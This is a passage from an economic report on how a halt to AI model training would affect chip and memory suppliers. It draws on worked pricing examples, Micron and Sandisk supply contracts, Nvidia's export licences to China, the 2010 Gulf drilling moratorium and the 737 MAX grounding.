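The buyer and supplier would still have to decide what happens if the government extends the halt. If the contract sets a calendar date for delivery, the buyer has to pay for chips it can't yet use for training. If delivery waits for the ban to lift, the supplier has to store them. In the earlier stock example, a chip's price fell from 100 to 20 when a new generation arrived just after month 12. With a 10 per cent chance of an extension, the expected loss is 0.1 × 80, or 8. A buyer that accepted the calendar date should therefore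 offer about 92 instead of 100.

In an open-ended conditional halt, suppliers cannot promise a delivery date, but they can sell the right to future capacity. The buyer pays a fee, and in return the supplier keeps a production line ready to start on the buyer's order as soon as training resumes.

The earlier example of an idle line gives a price for that right. Keeping the line ready cost 5 a month, while mothballing it cost 1 a month plus 80 for the closure, the restart and the missed sales. If the halt lasts 36 months on average and ends without warning, the expected costs are:

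- Keeping the line ready: 36 × 5 = 180
- Mothballing it: (36 × 1) + 80 = 116

Keeping the line ready costs the supplier 64 more than mothballing it, so the supplier will mothball it unless the buyer pays at least that much. Over an expected 36 months, the minimum fee is 64 / 36, or about 1.78 a month. If receiving its chips four months late would cost the buyer 90, it would pay up to 90 / 36, or 2.50 a month. Any monthly fee between 1.78 and 2.50 leaves both companies better off on average, before interest. The contract reduces their combined loss because the buyer saves more than the supplier spends to keep the line ready.

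If the average halt were 15 months, the supplier would keep the line ready without a fee, so buyers would be paying only for their place in the queue.

How the buyer pays also affects who carries the risk of a long halt. The table compares a monthly fee of 1.78 with a single upfront payment of 64.

| Actual length of halt | Supplier's cost with monthly fee | Supplier's cost with single fee | Cost of mothballing without a fee |
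|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19 | −34 (a gain) | 86 |
| 36 months | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| 72 months | 232 | 296 | 152 |

The single fee leaves the supplier with more of the risk. It also gives the supplier a reason to mothball the line as soon as it is paid, so the buyer would want a penalty for late delivery. A monthly fee avoids that problem, but the buyer may stop paying once it no longer expects the halt to end early. If the halt is long, keeping the line ready could cost the supplier more than mothballing it. To remove that risk, the supplier would have to charge 4 a month, which is more than this buyer would pay.

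Under run-by-run approval, the supplier can charge for the risk that a regulator refuses the permit. For example, a batch might sell for 100 if the lab gets its permit and for 20 if it does not, with a 70 per cent chance of approval. A refusal charge of 80 would leave the supplier with 100 either way. Alternatively, the supplier could let labs cancel free of charge, raise the price to (100 − 0.3 × 20) / 0.7, or about 134, and still receive 100 on average.

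But labs know more than suppliers about their own applications. A lab with a 90 per cent chance of approval would expect to pay 8 extra under the refusal charge and 31 extra under the higher price with free cancellation. A lab with a 50 per cent chance would expect to pay 40 and 17 extra, respectively. If the supplier offered both contracts, the weakest applicants would choose free cancellation, so a price of 134 would no longer cover the cost of refusals.

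A supplier could avoid judging applications by demanding full payment before the permit decision, as Nvidia reportedly did with Chinese buyers whose chips still needed licences. It would have less need to do so during a shortage.

### Spot prices during and after a halt

The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery outside a long-term contract. Memory has an active spot market. Suppliers mostly sell AI processors under negotiated contracts, but dealers resell some of them and cloud companies rent them out by the hour, so a halt could affect their prices in ways similar to memory prices.

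Spot prices may fall if a halt leaves capacity idle, because a supplier that has already paid for its factory and staff gains from any sale that covers the extra cost of making one more chip. Memory prices could fall a long way before they reach that cost. Micron's gross margin was 87 per cent in the quarter to 3 September, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*, so goods it sold for $100 cost about $13 to make.

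The shortage has pushed up shop prices for memory. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that the average price of a common 32-gigabyte PC memory kit had risen by 363 per cent in a year. A return to the old price would be a fall of 78 per cent. Retail prices don't move exactly with spot prices, and a training halt alone would probably not end the shortage, but suppliers have much more to lose than they did in 2025.

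Long-term contracts can make spot prices less stable. Customers have already committed to more than 75 per cent of Micron's 2027 output, 鲍 reports. If a halt cut demand by 10 per cent of that output and contract customers still took everything they had promised to buy, the whole reduction would fall on the uncommitted 25 per cent, where demand would drop by 40 per cent. Contract customers with too much memory might also resell some, which would push the spot price lower.

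Buyers who expect prices to fall have a reason to wait, even if the ban does not apply to them. Suppose a chip for running existing models costs 100 today, will cost 85 in three months, and would earn its owner 4 a month. A buyer who waits gives up 12 in earnings but saves 15. When many buyers do this, current demand falls further and the price drops sooner. Buyers with urgent work would limit the fall, because they would lose more from each month of waiting.

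When the ban lifts, prices could rise sharply. If suppliers have mothballed lines that need four months to reopen, they can't increase production when the deferred orders arrive. The price of the chips on hand then has to rise until enough buyers give up or decide to wait.

A known end date would spread the price jump over the months before the halt ended. If traders expected a price of 100 in month 12, and three months of storage, interest and ageing cost 10, they would buy at any price below 90 in month 9, and their purchases would raise the price. In an open-ended halt, much of the adjustment could come in a day, on news that an agency had met the lifting condition. If training runs needed individual permits, prices would probably move most when one decision changed expectations about all the others.

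### The long-term agreements of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, memory makers had few contracts that would have protected them in a halt. In its accounts for the year to August 2025 (*Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*), Micron described nearly all its customer contracts as short-term and put its obligations beyond one year at only $143 million. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August 2026 that the industry's old "long-term" agreements had lasted 12 months and amounted to handshakes (박지은, 2026, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*).

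By June 2026, Micron had signed 16 take-or-pay contracts for specific volumes, according to *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, the transcript of a call with analysts. Most run for five years, to the end of 2030, and those with the car industry generally run for three. The 16 contracts together cover about 20 per cent of Micron's DRAM volume over the period and a third of its NAND, the memory that stores data when the power is off. Fourteen of them guarantee about $100 billion in revenue at minimum prices.

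The largest agreements set a price ceiling at the spring 2026 market price and a floor that holds for the whole term. Micron did not give the floor price, but said it would produce a gross margin well above that of its best quarter in any past cycle. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts that earlier peak margin in the low 60s per cent.

Micron's margins give a rough idea of how much protection this might provide. Its gross margin in the spring quarter was 84.9 per cent, so its costs were about $15 for every $100 of sales. If costs stayed the same and the price of those goods fell to $40, the margin would be 62 per cent. The floor should therefore be above 40 per cent of the spring price, perhaps well above, but it could still allow a large fall. The ceiling would stop Micron from gaining much on existing products if prices jumped when a halt ended,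 though it can negotiate higher prices for new ones.

Customers agreed to provide $22 billion in security for these contracts. According to S&P Global (2026), about $18 billion of that was cash and $4 billion was letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer does not. By 30 September, Micron had 26 agreements with about $150 billion in minimum revenue and $32 billion in customer commitments, mostly cash. Some of the agreements now extend to 2031.

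*Micron-Chef* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Mehrotra has insisted, most recently in November, that customers cannot leave the contracts. His statement rules out leaving at will, but it leaves open whether a customer could use a clause on government action to suspend its purchases during a training ban.

Sandisk, which makes NAND memory, had five similar contracts in April 2026 and ten by August (Sandisk 2026). Pulse 2.0 puts the minimum expected revenue from the ten at $93.9 billion and the financial guarantees at $16.5 billion. Some of the guarantees are refundable deposits. Outside financial institutions have issued or hold another $5 billion in collateral, which Sandisk would record on its balance sheet only if a customer defaulted or broke the contract in specified ways.

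Long-term agreements have spread across the memory industry. They usually last three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Samsung and SK Hynix are also expanding their long-term contracts with major customers, according to 박지은.

Samsung's agreement with Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, gives much weaker protection. The companies estimated that their collaboration would be worth more than $200 billion through 2030. Their announcement, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom expand strategic collaboration across memory and foundry tech*, describes a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that normally does not oblige anyone to buy. Fortune (2026) nevertheless called it a contract that Samsung had won. 조 (2026) reported on 25 July, in *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력*, that the companies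 had begun talks towards contracts. If a halt began before they signed any, Broadcom could order less.

Samsung's March agreement to supply AMD with memory for AI chips is also a memorandum, according to Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026). Samsung does have a contract with the carmaker Tesla, signed in 2025, to manufacture processors. Yang's *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push* (2026) gives the contract's value as $16.5 billion, about a twelfth of the Broadcom estimate.

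### When customers cannot pay or ask for new terms

Micron's $32 billion in security equals about 21 per cent of its $150 billion in minimum revenue. Sandisk's guarantees equal about 18 per cent. If Micron's minimum payments were spread evenly between October 2026 and the end of 2030, the security would cover roughly 11 months of them. That would be substantial protection in a fixed 12-month halt, especially since only some customers would default, but much less adequate in a three-year halt.

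The protection also shrinks over time because Micron will return the cash to customers, mostly in the second half of the contracts. S&P Global describes the deposits as unrestricted, so Micron can spend them in the meantime. If a halt began in 2029, Micron might have to refund customers that had met their obligations while others were failing to pay.

Beyond the deposit, a supplier can collect only what the customer is able to pay, even if a court rules in the supplier's favor. Hemlock, the silicon supplier that Kyocera challenged, won nearly $800 million in damages and interest from a subsidiary of the German solar company SolarWorld in 2016. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

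A customer that can afford to pay may still ask for new terms, and suppliers often agree. According to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis summarised in *存储的风险* (龙, 2026), when demand fell, chip makers renegotiated or postponed many of the contracts they had signed during the pandemic shortage. Microchip Technology, which makes small control chips, introduced a long-term commitment programme for customers in 2021 and later dropped it. Its chief executive, Steve Sanghi, said the company would not force customers to buy things they did not need.

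Suppliers had practical reasons for giving way. If they deliver unwanted chips, the customer will use them up before ordering more, so the supplier loses later sales. It may also lose the customer to a more flexible rival. The pandemic contracts are imperfect evidence about Micron's, which have larger deposits and stricter terms, but these reasons would still apply.

Renegotiation can also benefit both sides. In the earlier example, the batch sells for 100, costs 40 to make and is worth 20 during the halt. If the supplier has not yet made it, enforcing the order gives the supplier a profit of 60 and costs the buyer 80. If the buyer instead pays 70 to cancel, each is better off by 10, because cancelling avoids spending 40 to make chips worth 20.

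Cancelling makes less sense if training will resume soon. In the stock example, a chip would still be worth 100 after a halt fixed at 12 months, so the companies should keep the order and move the delivery date. If the halt had no end date and an average length of 36 months, the same chip would have an expected value of 42.7, barely more than its cost of 40. A buyer slightly more pessimistic than the supplier would then want to cancel while the supplier wanted to continue, and they could argue for months about the lifting date.

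Suppliers also reopen contracts when the market favours them. *Memory price relief for PC brands is expected to be temporary* (Lee, 2026) reported in July that memory makers were renegotiating contracts for high-bandwidth memory. A buyer that accepted higher prices in a shortage will probably expect some flexibility in return during a halt.

A general halt would strain many customers at once because, as 龙 points out, contracts along the supply chain depend on one another. Oracle, a cloud company with a very large OpenAI contract, had $638 billion in undelivered customer contracts by mid-2026. If OpenAI could not pay for its share, Oracle would still owe its own suppliers for its firm orders.

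Micron's position looks stronger because four of its first 16 agreements are with very large cloud companies, according to Lichtenberg. These companies could probably keep paying through a year-long halt even if some labs could not, and the cloud companies' shareholders would then bear much of the loss. But they are also the customers Micron most needs to keep on good terms with, so their requests for new terms may be a greater risk to Micron than their bankruptcy.

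## Chip export licences to China as evidence on case-by-case approval

American export licensing is the closest precedent for run-by-run approval. Since April 2025, Nvidia and AMD have needed the US government's permission to sell China even the weakened AI chips they had designed to meet earlier export limits. US and Chinese officials have since allowed, taxed, discouraged and blocked these sales, and the companies have repeatedly had to change their plans.

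### April 2025: a licence requirement without notice

Nvidia's main AI chip for China was the H20, a slower version of its Hopper chips. Chinese companies ordered more H20s in early 2025, partly for use with DeepSeek's AI models. *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (heise, 2025) suggests they may also have been buying ahead of restrictions they expected from the Trump administration. If so, fear of a ban added to the stock Nvidia was holding when the restrictions came.

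On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Six days later, Nvidia told investors that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Officials could grant exceptions, but Nvidia had no date to plan around.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter ending 27 April 2025 before the US began requiring a licence to export them to China (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and parts it had promised to buy. Without the charge, its adjusted gross margin would have been 71.3 per cent instead of 61 per cent.

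On Nvidia's results call (*NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said the rule gave no grace period for selling existing stock. Nvidia had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it reused some materials. Kress said the H20 had no market outside China, and Huang said Nvidia was writing off stock it could not sell or repurpose.

In the quarter after it wrote down its H20 chips, Nvidia sold about $650 million of them outside China and reversed $180 million of the write-down (Nvidia, 2025). Those sales replaced only about 6 per cent of the $10.5 billion it had lost in China, even though customers elsewhere were short of AI chips.

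AMD had a similar chip for China, the MI308, and took a charge of about $800 million on it in the second quarter of 2025. After receiving licences, it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the fourth quarter and reversed about $360 million of the charge, nearly half. It could do this because its customers still wanted the chips when the licences came.

### Licences with few buyers

Nvidia changed its production plans three times in five months. After the April rule, it cancelled orders and gave up H20 capacity at TSMC, which used the lines for other customers, according to Reuters. In mid-July, the US government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, and Reuters reported two weeks later that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s. By late August, after Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the chip, Nvidia had reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it.

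Huang said in July that making H20s from scratch would take nine months. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports that lead times for some products have exceeded 12 months. The opening that began in July had largely closed by the end of August, so Nvidia could have filled orders only from stock. Under run-by-run approval, a supplier would face the same problem if the regulator changed its policy faster than the supplier could make chips.

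The government granted the first usable licences in August. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, officials expected to receive 15 per cent or more of the revenue from licensed sales, but they never published a regulation requiring it. If a chip cost 25 to make and sold for 100 (invented numbers), a 15 per cent payment would cut the profit from 75 to 60. Nvidia had already written off its H20s, so it would still have gained from selling them on those terms.

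Few customers bought H20s under the August licences. Nvidia told investors in August that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips in the next quarter if political problems eased. VectorShift reports that Nvidia sold about $50 million because the large orders never came. Sales under the licences had reached only about $60 million by the time of Nvidia's annual report.

Chinese officials had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities, after proposals in the United States to require certain features in AI chips. Nvidia denied that it did. In September, China's antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them the degraded products that American export controls required. Complying with those controls had therefore exposed Nvidia to penalties in China.

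### The H200 and a second set of permits

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger Hopper chip than the H20, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The new rule required testing in the United States and capped sales of each chip to China at half of its US sales. Exporters also had to certify that production for China would not take foundry capacity from American customers. In a shortage, this requirement made it hard for a supplier to reserve production lines for licensed orders.

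Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February, for small amounts and specific customers. The chips had to enter the United States for inspection before going to China, which made them subject to a 25 per cent import tariff. Nvidia warned in its annual report that it might not be able to pass the tariff on to customers. It also did not yet know whether China would admit the chips.

Whether Nvidia asked Chinese buyers to pay in advance remains disputed. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Nvidia was demanding full payment upfront for H200s, with no refunds or cancellations. Nvidia denied requiring upfront payment and said it would never make customers pay for products they did not receive. The annual report's account of the licence describes the inspection and the tariff but no payment terms. Advance payment would have made commercial sense for Nvidia because buyers would have borne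 the risk that their own government might refuse delivery.

The evidence that Nvidia moved capacity to other products is better, although it also comes from the press. TSMC gave H20 lines to other customers in 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Nvidia had shifted TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin. Later that month, Huang said the company was restarting H200 production because it had received licences and orders. The H200 and Vera Rubin use different manufacturing processes and memory, so Nvidia probably redirected future orders and packaging capacity more than it converted existing lines.

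Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China in the first half of 2026. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more buyers had licences by July but deliveries were negligible. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026).

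China then introduced its own case-by-case permits. In August, it let the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. A buyer could therefore have both governments' approval and still be unable to use its chips.

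Even so, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Its forecasts in February, May and August had all assumed no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres. This caution did Nvidia little harm while other customers wanted everything it could make, and the $2.4 billion was only about 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter.

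On 16 November, the US government issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The next day Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. The company again left China out of its forecast, although the US government had approved the sales, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

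Nvidia's board also set up a committee on national security and export controls, to which the company's trade compliance staff would report directly. One Chinese analyst told the state-run *Global Times* that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than the law required (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*). On the 17 November results call, Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said the board had accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him (Tao and Chi, 2026). Huang had defended sales to China for years. According to Ehsan's report on the chip-share swings of late November, the board reinstated him six days after the call, so Nvidia's position on China may change again.

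### Losses from refusal, delay and reversal

The largest of the documented losses came when the US government withdrew a permission on which Nvidia had based its production. Most of the documented losses did not come from officials refusing an application.

| Period | Main obstacle | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | The US government suddenly required licences | About $10.5 billion in missed sales and a $4.5 billion charge |
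| August 2025 to January 2026 | China discouraged purchases | About $60 million in licensed H20 sales |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | Both governments were slow to approve H200 sales | Hardly any H200 deliveries |
| From November 2026 | Nvidia stopped shipping after new US rules | Loss of a market worth $2.4 billion in the previous quarter |

The missed sales and the charge in the first row overlap, so adding them would count some costs twice. Nvidia would have received $10.5 billion from selling the chips but would also have had to pay to make them. Its lost profit to the end of July was therefore $10.5 billion minus any costs it avoided.

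The charge roughly measures what the lack of notice cost Nvidia. With enough warning, Nvidia could have saved up to $4.5 billion by no longer making H20s and ordering their parts, but it would still have lost the profit on the sales. On these figures, the lack of notice accounts for more than two-fifths of a loss of at most $10.5 billion. The true share may be lower, since Nvidia probably intended to sell some of the written-off stock after July.

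China's resistance in late 2025 comes closest to a refusal. Nvidia had licences and finished chips but hardly any orders. The sales it missed are hard to value, because some Chinese customers might have chosen domestic chips anyway. Nvidia's forecast of $2 billion to $5 billion in sales for a single quarter suggests the loss was substantial, but it made that forecast before it knew how strongly China would object.

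Delay hurt the H200 more than Nvidia's accounts show. Eight months passed between Trump's announcement and the first reported Chinese import permits. By the quarter when Nvidia sold large numbers of Hopper chips to China, it was also shipping Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer. James argues that the H200 arrived too late because Chinese suppliers had already taken much of the market.

Nvidia also says in its annual report that its absence from China helped competitors build their own base of customers and software developers. Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants looser controls, and China wanted a domestic chip industry regardless. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise says China would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. Still,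 a customer that has rewritten its software for another chip is unlikely to switch back as soon as a licence arrives. Long delays therefore probably turned some deferred sales into lost ones.

According to Nvidia's annual report, the possibility of further controls has already reduced demand for its products and helped competitors whose chips are less likely to be restricted. Nvidia does not quantify this effect, but the effect is consistent with Handley and Limão's finding that Chinese exporters sold less while Congress could still raise tariffs.

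The licensing decisions were also closely correlated, so having several customers gave Nvidia little protection. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals in the months before November 2026. One official could therefore affect many applications at once, as in the earlier example of lenient and strict years.

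### How a global training halt would differ

Nvidia could sell nearly everything else it made while it was losing sales in China. Its total revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $46.7 billion in the next, despite selling no H20s in China. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the quarter to January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese refusals did not make it reduce its total orders for parts and capacity.

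The rules of November 2026 are a larger test. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that they could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That is 10 to 14 per cent of annual data-centre revenue at the October quarter's rate. Kress replied that total revenue would not suffer, because customers were already waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin.

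In a global halt, Nvidia could not make up for lost training orders by selling to labs in other countries, because those labs would face the same ban. It could still sell chips for inference, but labs would also move their existing training chips to inference. The record of chip export licences to China therefore probably understates how much a global halt would reduce total sales, and it gives no direct evidence of how far Nvidia or its suppliers would cut production.

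In other respects, the comparison may overstate the losses from a halt. Export controls kept the H20 out of China for every purpose, including running existing models, which a training halt would still allow. Nvidia also designed the H20 for China alone, whereas most of its AI chips suit customers everywhere. A training halt could therefore force Nvidia to write off a smaller share of its stock, at least until inference customers had all the chips they needed.

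Suppliers would have less control over training permits than they had over export licences. Nvidia could apply for export licences itself, lobby the officials who issued them and redesign its chips to meet the limits, as it did with the H20. The lab would apply for a training permit, and much of the decision would depend on its model and safeguards. A supplier might not learn that an application was in trouble until the lab cancelled its order. A regulator could approve a later run if the lab improved its safety work, but the supplier could not do that work for it.

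A training run could also need approval from two authorities, as under the 2025 proposal for an international AI agency described earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each authority approves 70 per cent of runs. If their decisions are independent, 49 per cent of runs get both approvals. If each tends to refuse what the other accepts, the share could fall to 40 per cent. China's reaction to the H20 was closer to the case of opposed decisions, because American proposals to put safeguards in the chips gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust the chips.

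## Supplier losses in two other halts: Gulf drilling in 2010 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two halts in other industries give a better idea of what happens to suppliers when their customers have to stop work, because Nvidia could sell its other chips elsewhere while it was losing sales in China. In 2010 the US government banned most new deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The ban started with an end date and turned into case-by-case approval. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020 without setting an end date in advance.

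### A six-month ban and the wait for permits

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, exploded off Louisiana, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month suspension of most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. Wells already producing oil could continue, much as existing AI models could keep running during a training halt.

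The most exposed suppliers were drilling contractors such as Transocean and Diamond Offshore, which own rigs and rent them to oil companies by the day. Smaller firms that provided boats, pipe and repairs also depended on the drilling.

| Date | Event | End date that suppliers could expect |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2010 | Six-month ban begins | Late November |
| 22 June | A federal court blocks the ban | Unclear, because the government appealed |
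| 12 July | Salazar issues a new ban | 30 November or earlier |
| 12 October | Salazar lifts the ban | First permits by the end of the year |
| 28 February 2011 | The regulator approves the first deepwater permit | More permits within weeks or months |

The court ruling made drilling legal again for 20 days, but the rigs stayed idle. According to the federal inter-agency report *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), an appeals court refused on 8 July to restore the ban because the government had not shown that drilling was likely to resume. Oil companies probably did not want to start expensive wells that a new order could interrupt, and a new order came on 12 July.

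Salazar could lift the July ban before its end date if the government resolved its concerns about drilling safety, blowout containment and spill cleanup, and he lifted it seven weeks early. According to the Interior Department's *Salazar* (2010), each oil company then had to show that it could quickly obtain equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it had followed the new rules. NOIA (2010), an offshore industry association, doubted that the announcement was more than symbolic until officials issued permits.

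Michael Bromwich, the head of the drilling regulator, had said the first permits would come by the end of 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*. The regulator approved the first one on 28 February 2011 (BOEMRE, 2011). That permit allowed Noble Energy to continue drilling a well it had abandoned because of the ban.

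The ban lasted 137 days, counting the three weeks when the court had blocked it. The first permit came 139 days after the ban ended, so a contractor that planned to restart on the official date would have waited about twice as long as it expected. The ban's end date probably mattered less than 17 February, when, according to BOEMRE, the industry showed that it could contain a blowout on the seabed. The first permit followed 11 days later, so contractors could have learned more from progress on the containment equipment than from the official date.

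### What happened to rigs and contracts

Most deepwater rigs stayed in the Gulf while the ban had an end date. Of the 46 there in April 2010, 41 remained on 10 September. According to the inter-agency report, companies said they were waiting to see what happened but could not keep doing so through a longer ban. The report predicted few further layoffs as long as the ban seemed likely to end within the announced six months.

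Some oil companies tried to leave their rig contracts by claiming force majeure. Others agreed with contractors to pay a lower standby rate. Morningstar's *2011 Gulf Outlook for the Offshore Drillers* attributes these agreements partly to the ban's limited length and partly to the likelihood that a company leaving a contract would have to pay the rest of it.

NS Energy's *Noble signs agreement on Clyde Boudreaux* (2010) gives the terms for one rig. Its owner, Noble Corporation, agreed with Noble Energy, a separate company, to accept $145,000 a day from 15 June to 12 December. They planned to follow this with a new contract at $397,500 a day for the time left on the old one. Over 180 days, the lower rate would bring in about $45 million less. But Noble Corporation would still get the remaining work, so it would receive much of that income later.

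The standby period covered a six-month halt but ended 11 weeks before the first permit, although the two sides could agree to extend it. Transocean made a safer arrangement with some customers (Transocean, 2011). Its standby rates applied during the ban and for as long as customers could not get permits, and each day on standby added a day to the contract. A later restart therefore delayed Transocean's work at the full rate but did not reduce it.

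Diamond Offshore had less success with its rig Ocean Monarch. Its customer, Anadarko, claimed force majeure in June 2010 with about three years left on the contract, and sued to confirm that it could leave. Diamond Offshore's *Form 10-K* for 2010 shows that, as of October, the company expected $394 million in revenue from the contract. It disputed Anadarko's claim but had removed the contract from its order backlog by February 2011. It had also laid up two floating rigs and four smaller ones in the Gulf, and could not predict when the regulator would issue permits to its customers.

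More rigs may have left after the ban ended. Diamond Offshore reported in February 2011 that five floating rigs had gone. The Pelican Institute's *Ten Oil Rigs Have Exited Gulf Since Obama Moratorium Went Into Effect* later listed ten, including the Clyde Boudreaux. The institute opposed the ban and took its list from a senator's office, so the list is not neutral evidence. A Transocean filing placed two of the ten in the US Gulf in February 2011. If the list is correct, those two left at least four months after the government lifted the ban.

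The large contractors avoided much of the loss because they could move their rigs. Diamond Offshore earned 81 per cent of its revenue outside the United States in 2010, up from 66 per cent the year before, and its total revenue fell by 8 per cent. In December 2010 and January 2011, before regulators had issued any deepwater permits, it ordered two new drillships for about $1.2 billion. It could expect to use them off Brazil or West Africa if the Gulf stayed closed.

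### Rival estimates of the lost jobs

The government estimated in September 2010 that the six-month ban would temporarily eliminate up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. It also estimated that an average of about 2,000 of the 9,700 deepwater rig workers would lose their jobs or leave the region. Contractors kept most of the others, some of them on maintenance work, because skilled crews were expensive to replace.

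Earlier forecasts were much higher. A Louisiana oil industry association predicted 30,000 to 46,000 lost jobs, and most forecasters assumed that contractors would dismiss nearly all rig workers. The economist Joseph Mason estimated a loss of 19,536 jobs in a report publicised by the American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010).

Mason's estimate of job losses differs from the government's because the two treat employers' response to a temporary halt differently. The government estimated that spending on drilling would fall by $1.81 billion and that each job depended on about $92,000 of spending. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 19,700 lost jobs, almost the same as Mason's figure. The government then counted only 40 to 60 per cent of those jobs, because it expected that companies would keep staff through a short ban and that clean-up spending would create other work.

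The government had some evidence for this adjustment. Employment in the five Louisiana districts most dependent on deepwater drilling rose by 0.7 per cent from April to July. But BP said it had spent more than $8 billion on the spill in the first three months of the ban, while drilling spending had fallen by about $1 billion. BP's spending could therefore have supported employment even if the ban was doing considerable damage.

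The estimate also covered only the six months of the planned ban. In forecasting oil production, the government assumed that companies could get permits immediately afterwards, which turned out to be wrong. The loss estimate may have been reasonable for a six-month halt but too low for the longer one that suppliers experienced.

### How much drilling was lost after the ban

Rig counts suggest that more than half of the lost drilling came after October 2010. An average of 42 rigs were working in federal waters off Louisiana in the three months before the ban, according to the Louisiana Department of Natural Resources' *Louisiana OCS rig count at 43*. The count fell as low as 11 after the ban began and averaged about 27 through 2011.

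Even if only 11 rigs had worked throughout the four-and-a-half-month ban, the loss would have been 31 rigs × 4.5 months, or about 140 rig-months. A shortfall of 15 rigs throughout 2011 comes to 180 rig-months. The last weeks of 2010 would add to that, since only 20 rigs were working when 2011 began (Louisiana Department of Natural Resources). The weekly count did not pass 40 again until April 2012.

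These counts include shallow water, where low gas prices also discouraged drilling, and the spill would have made companies more cautious even without a ban. So slow permitting did not cause the whole shortfall, but it did delay shallow-water work, which the ban had never covered. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010) reported that officials issued 12 shallow-water permits in the six months after the blowout, compared with about 12 a month before it.

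Measures of the recovery in permits vary widely. Hart Energy's *Despite Lag, GoM Activity Continues to Grow* cites 51 approvals in the 12 months after the ban, about a third of the usual number. The Oil & Gas Journal's *US deepwater permits nearing issuance pace before Macondo oil spill* (2012) reports only slightly fewer deepwater permits in the year to March 2012 than in the year before the spill. The year to March 2012 leaves out most of the months when officials approved nothing, and the two counts probably include different kinds of permit. By September 2012, monthly deepwater approvals were above their average for the year before the spill, according to Beaubouef's *Pace of deepwater permits continues to rise*.

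Officials also took longer to approve the plans that companies must submit before drilling. A year after the ban ended, approval took an average of 118 days, compared with 61 historically (Marine News, 2011).

Smaller suppliers could not follow the rigs abroad so easily. Greenberg recalled in *Gulf activity picks up the pace post-Macondo* that equipment makers and repair firms had little work. The government had expected small businesses to suffer more than large ones because they had less money to keep paying idle staff. In the chip industry, this problem would affect specialised packaging and parts firms more than TSMC or Nvidia.

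### The 737 MAX and its moving return date

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Before airlines could fly it again in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve changes to its flight-control software and to pilot training. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions. The grounding was an open-ended conditional halt, and Boeing's own work strongly affected its length.

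Boeing expected a fairly short grounding and kept building. In April 2019 it cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 and parked the ones it could not deliver. Its public statements show that it expected the grounding to end long before the actual date, 18 November 2020.

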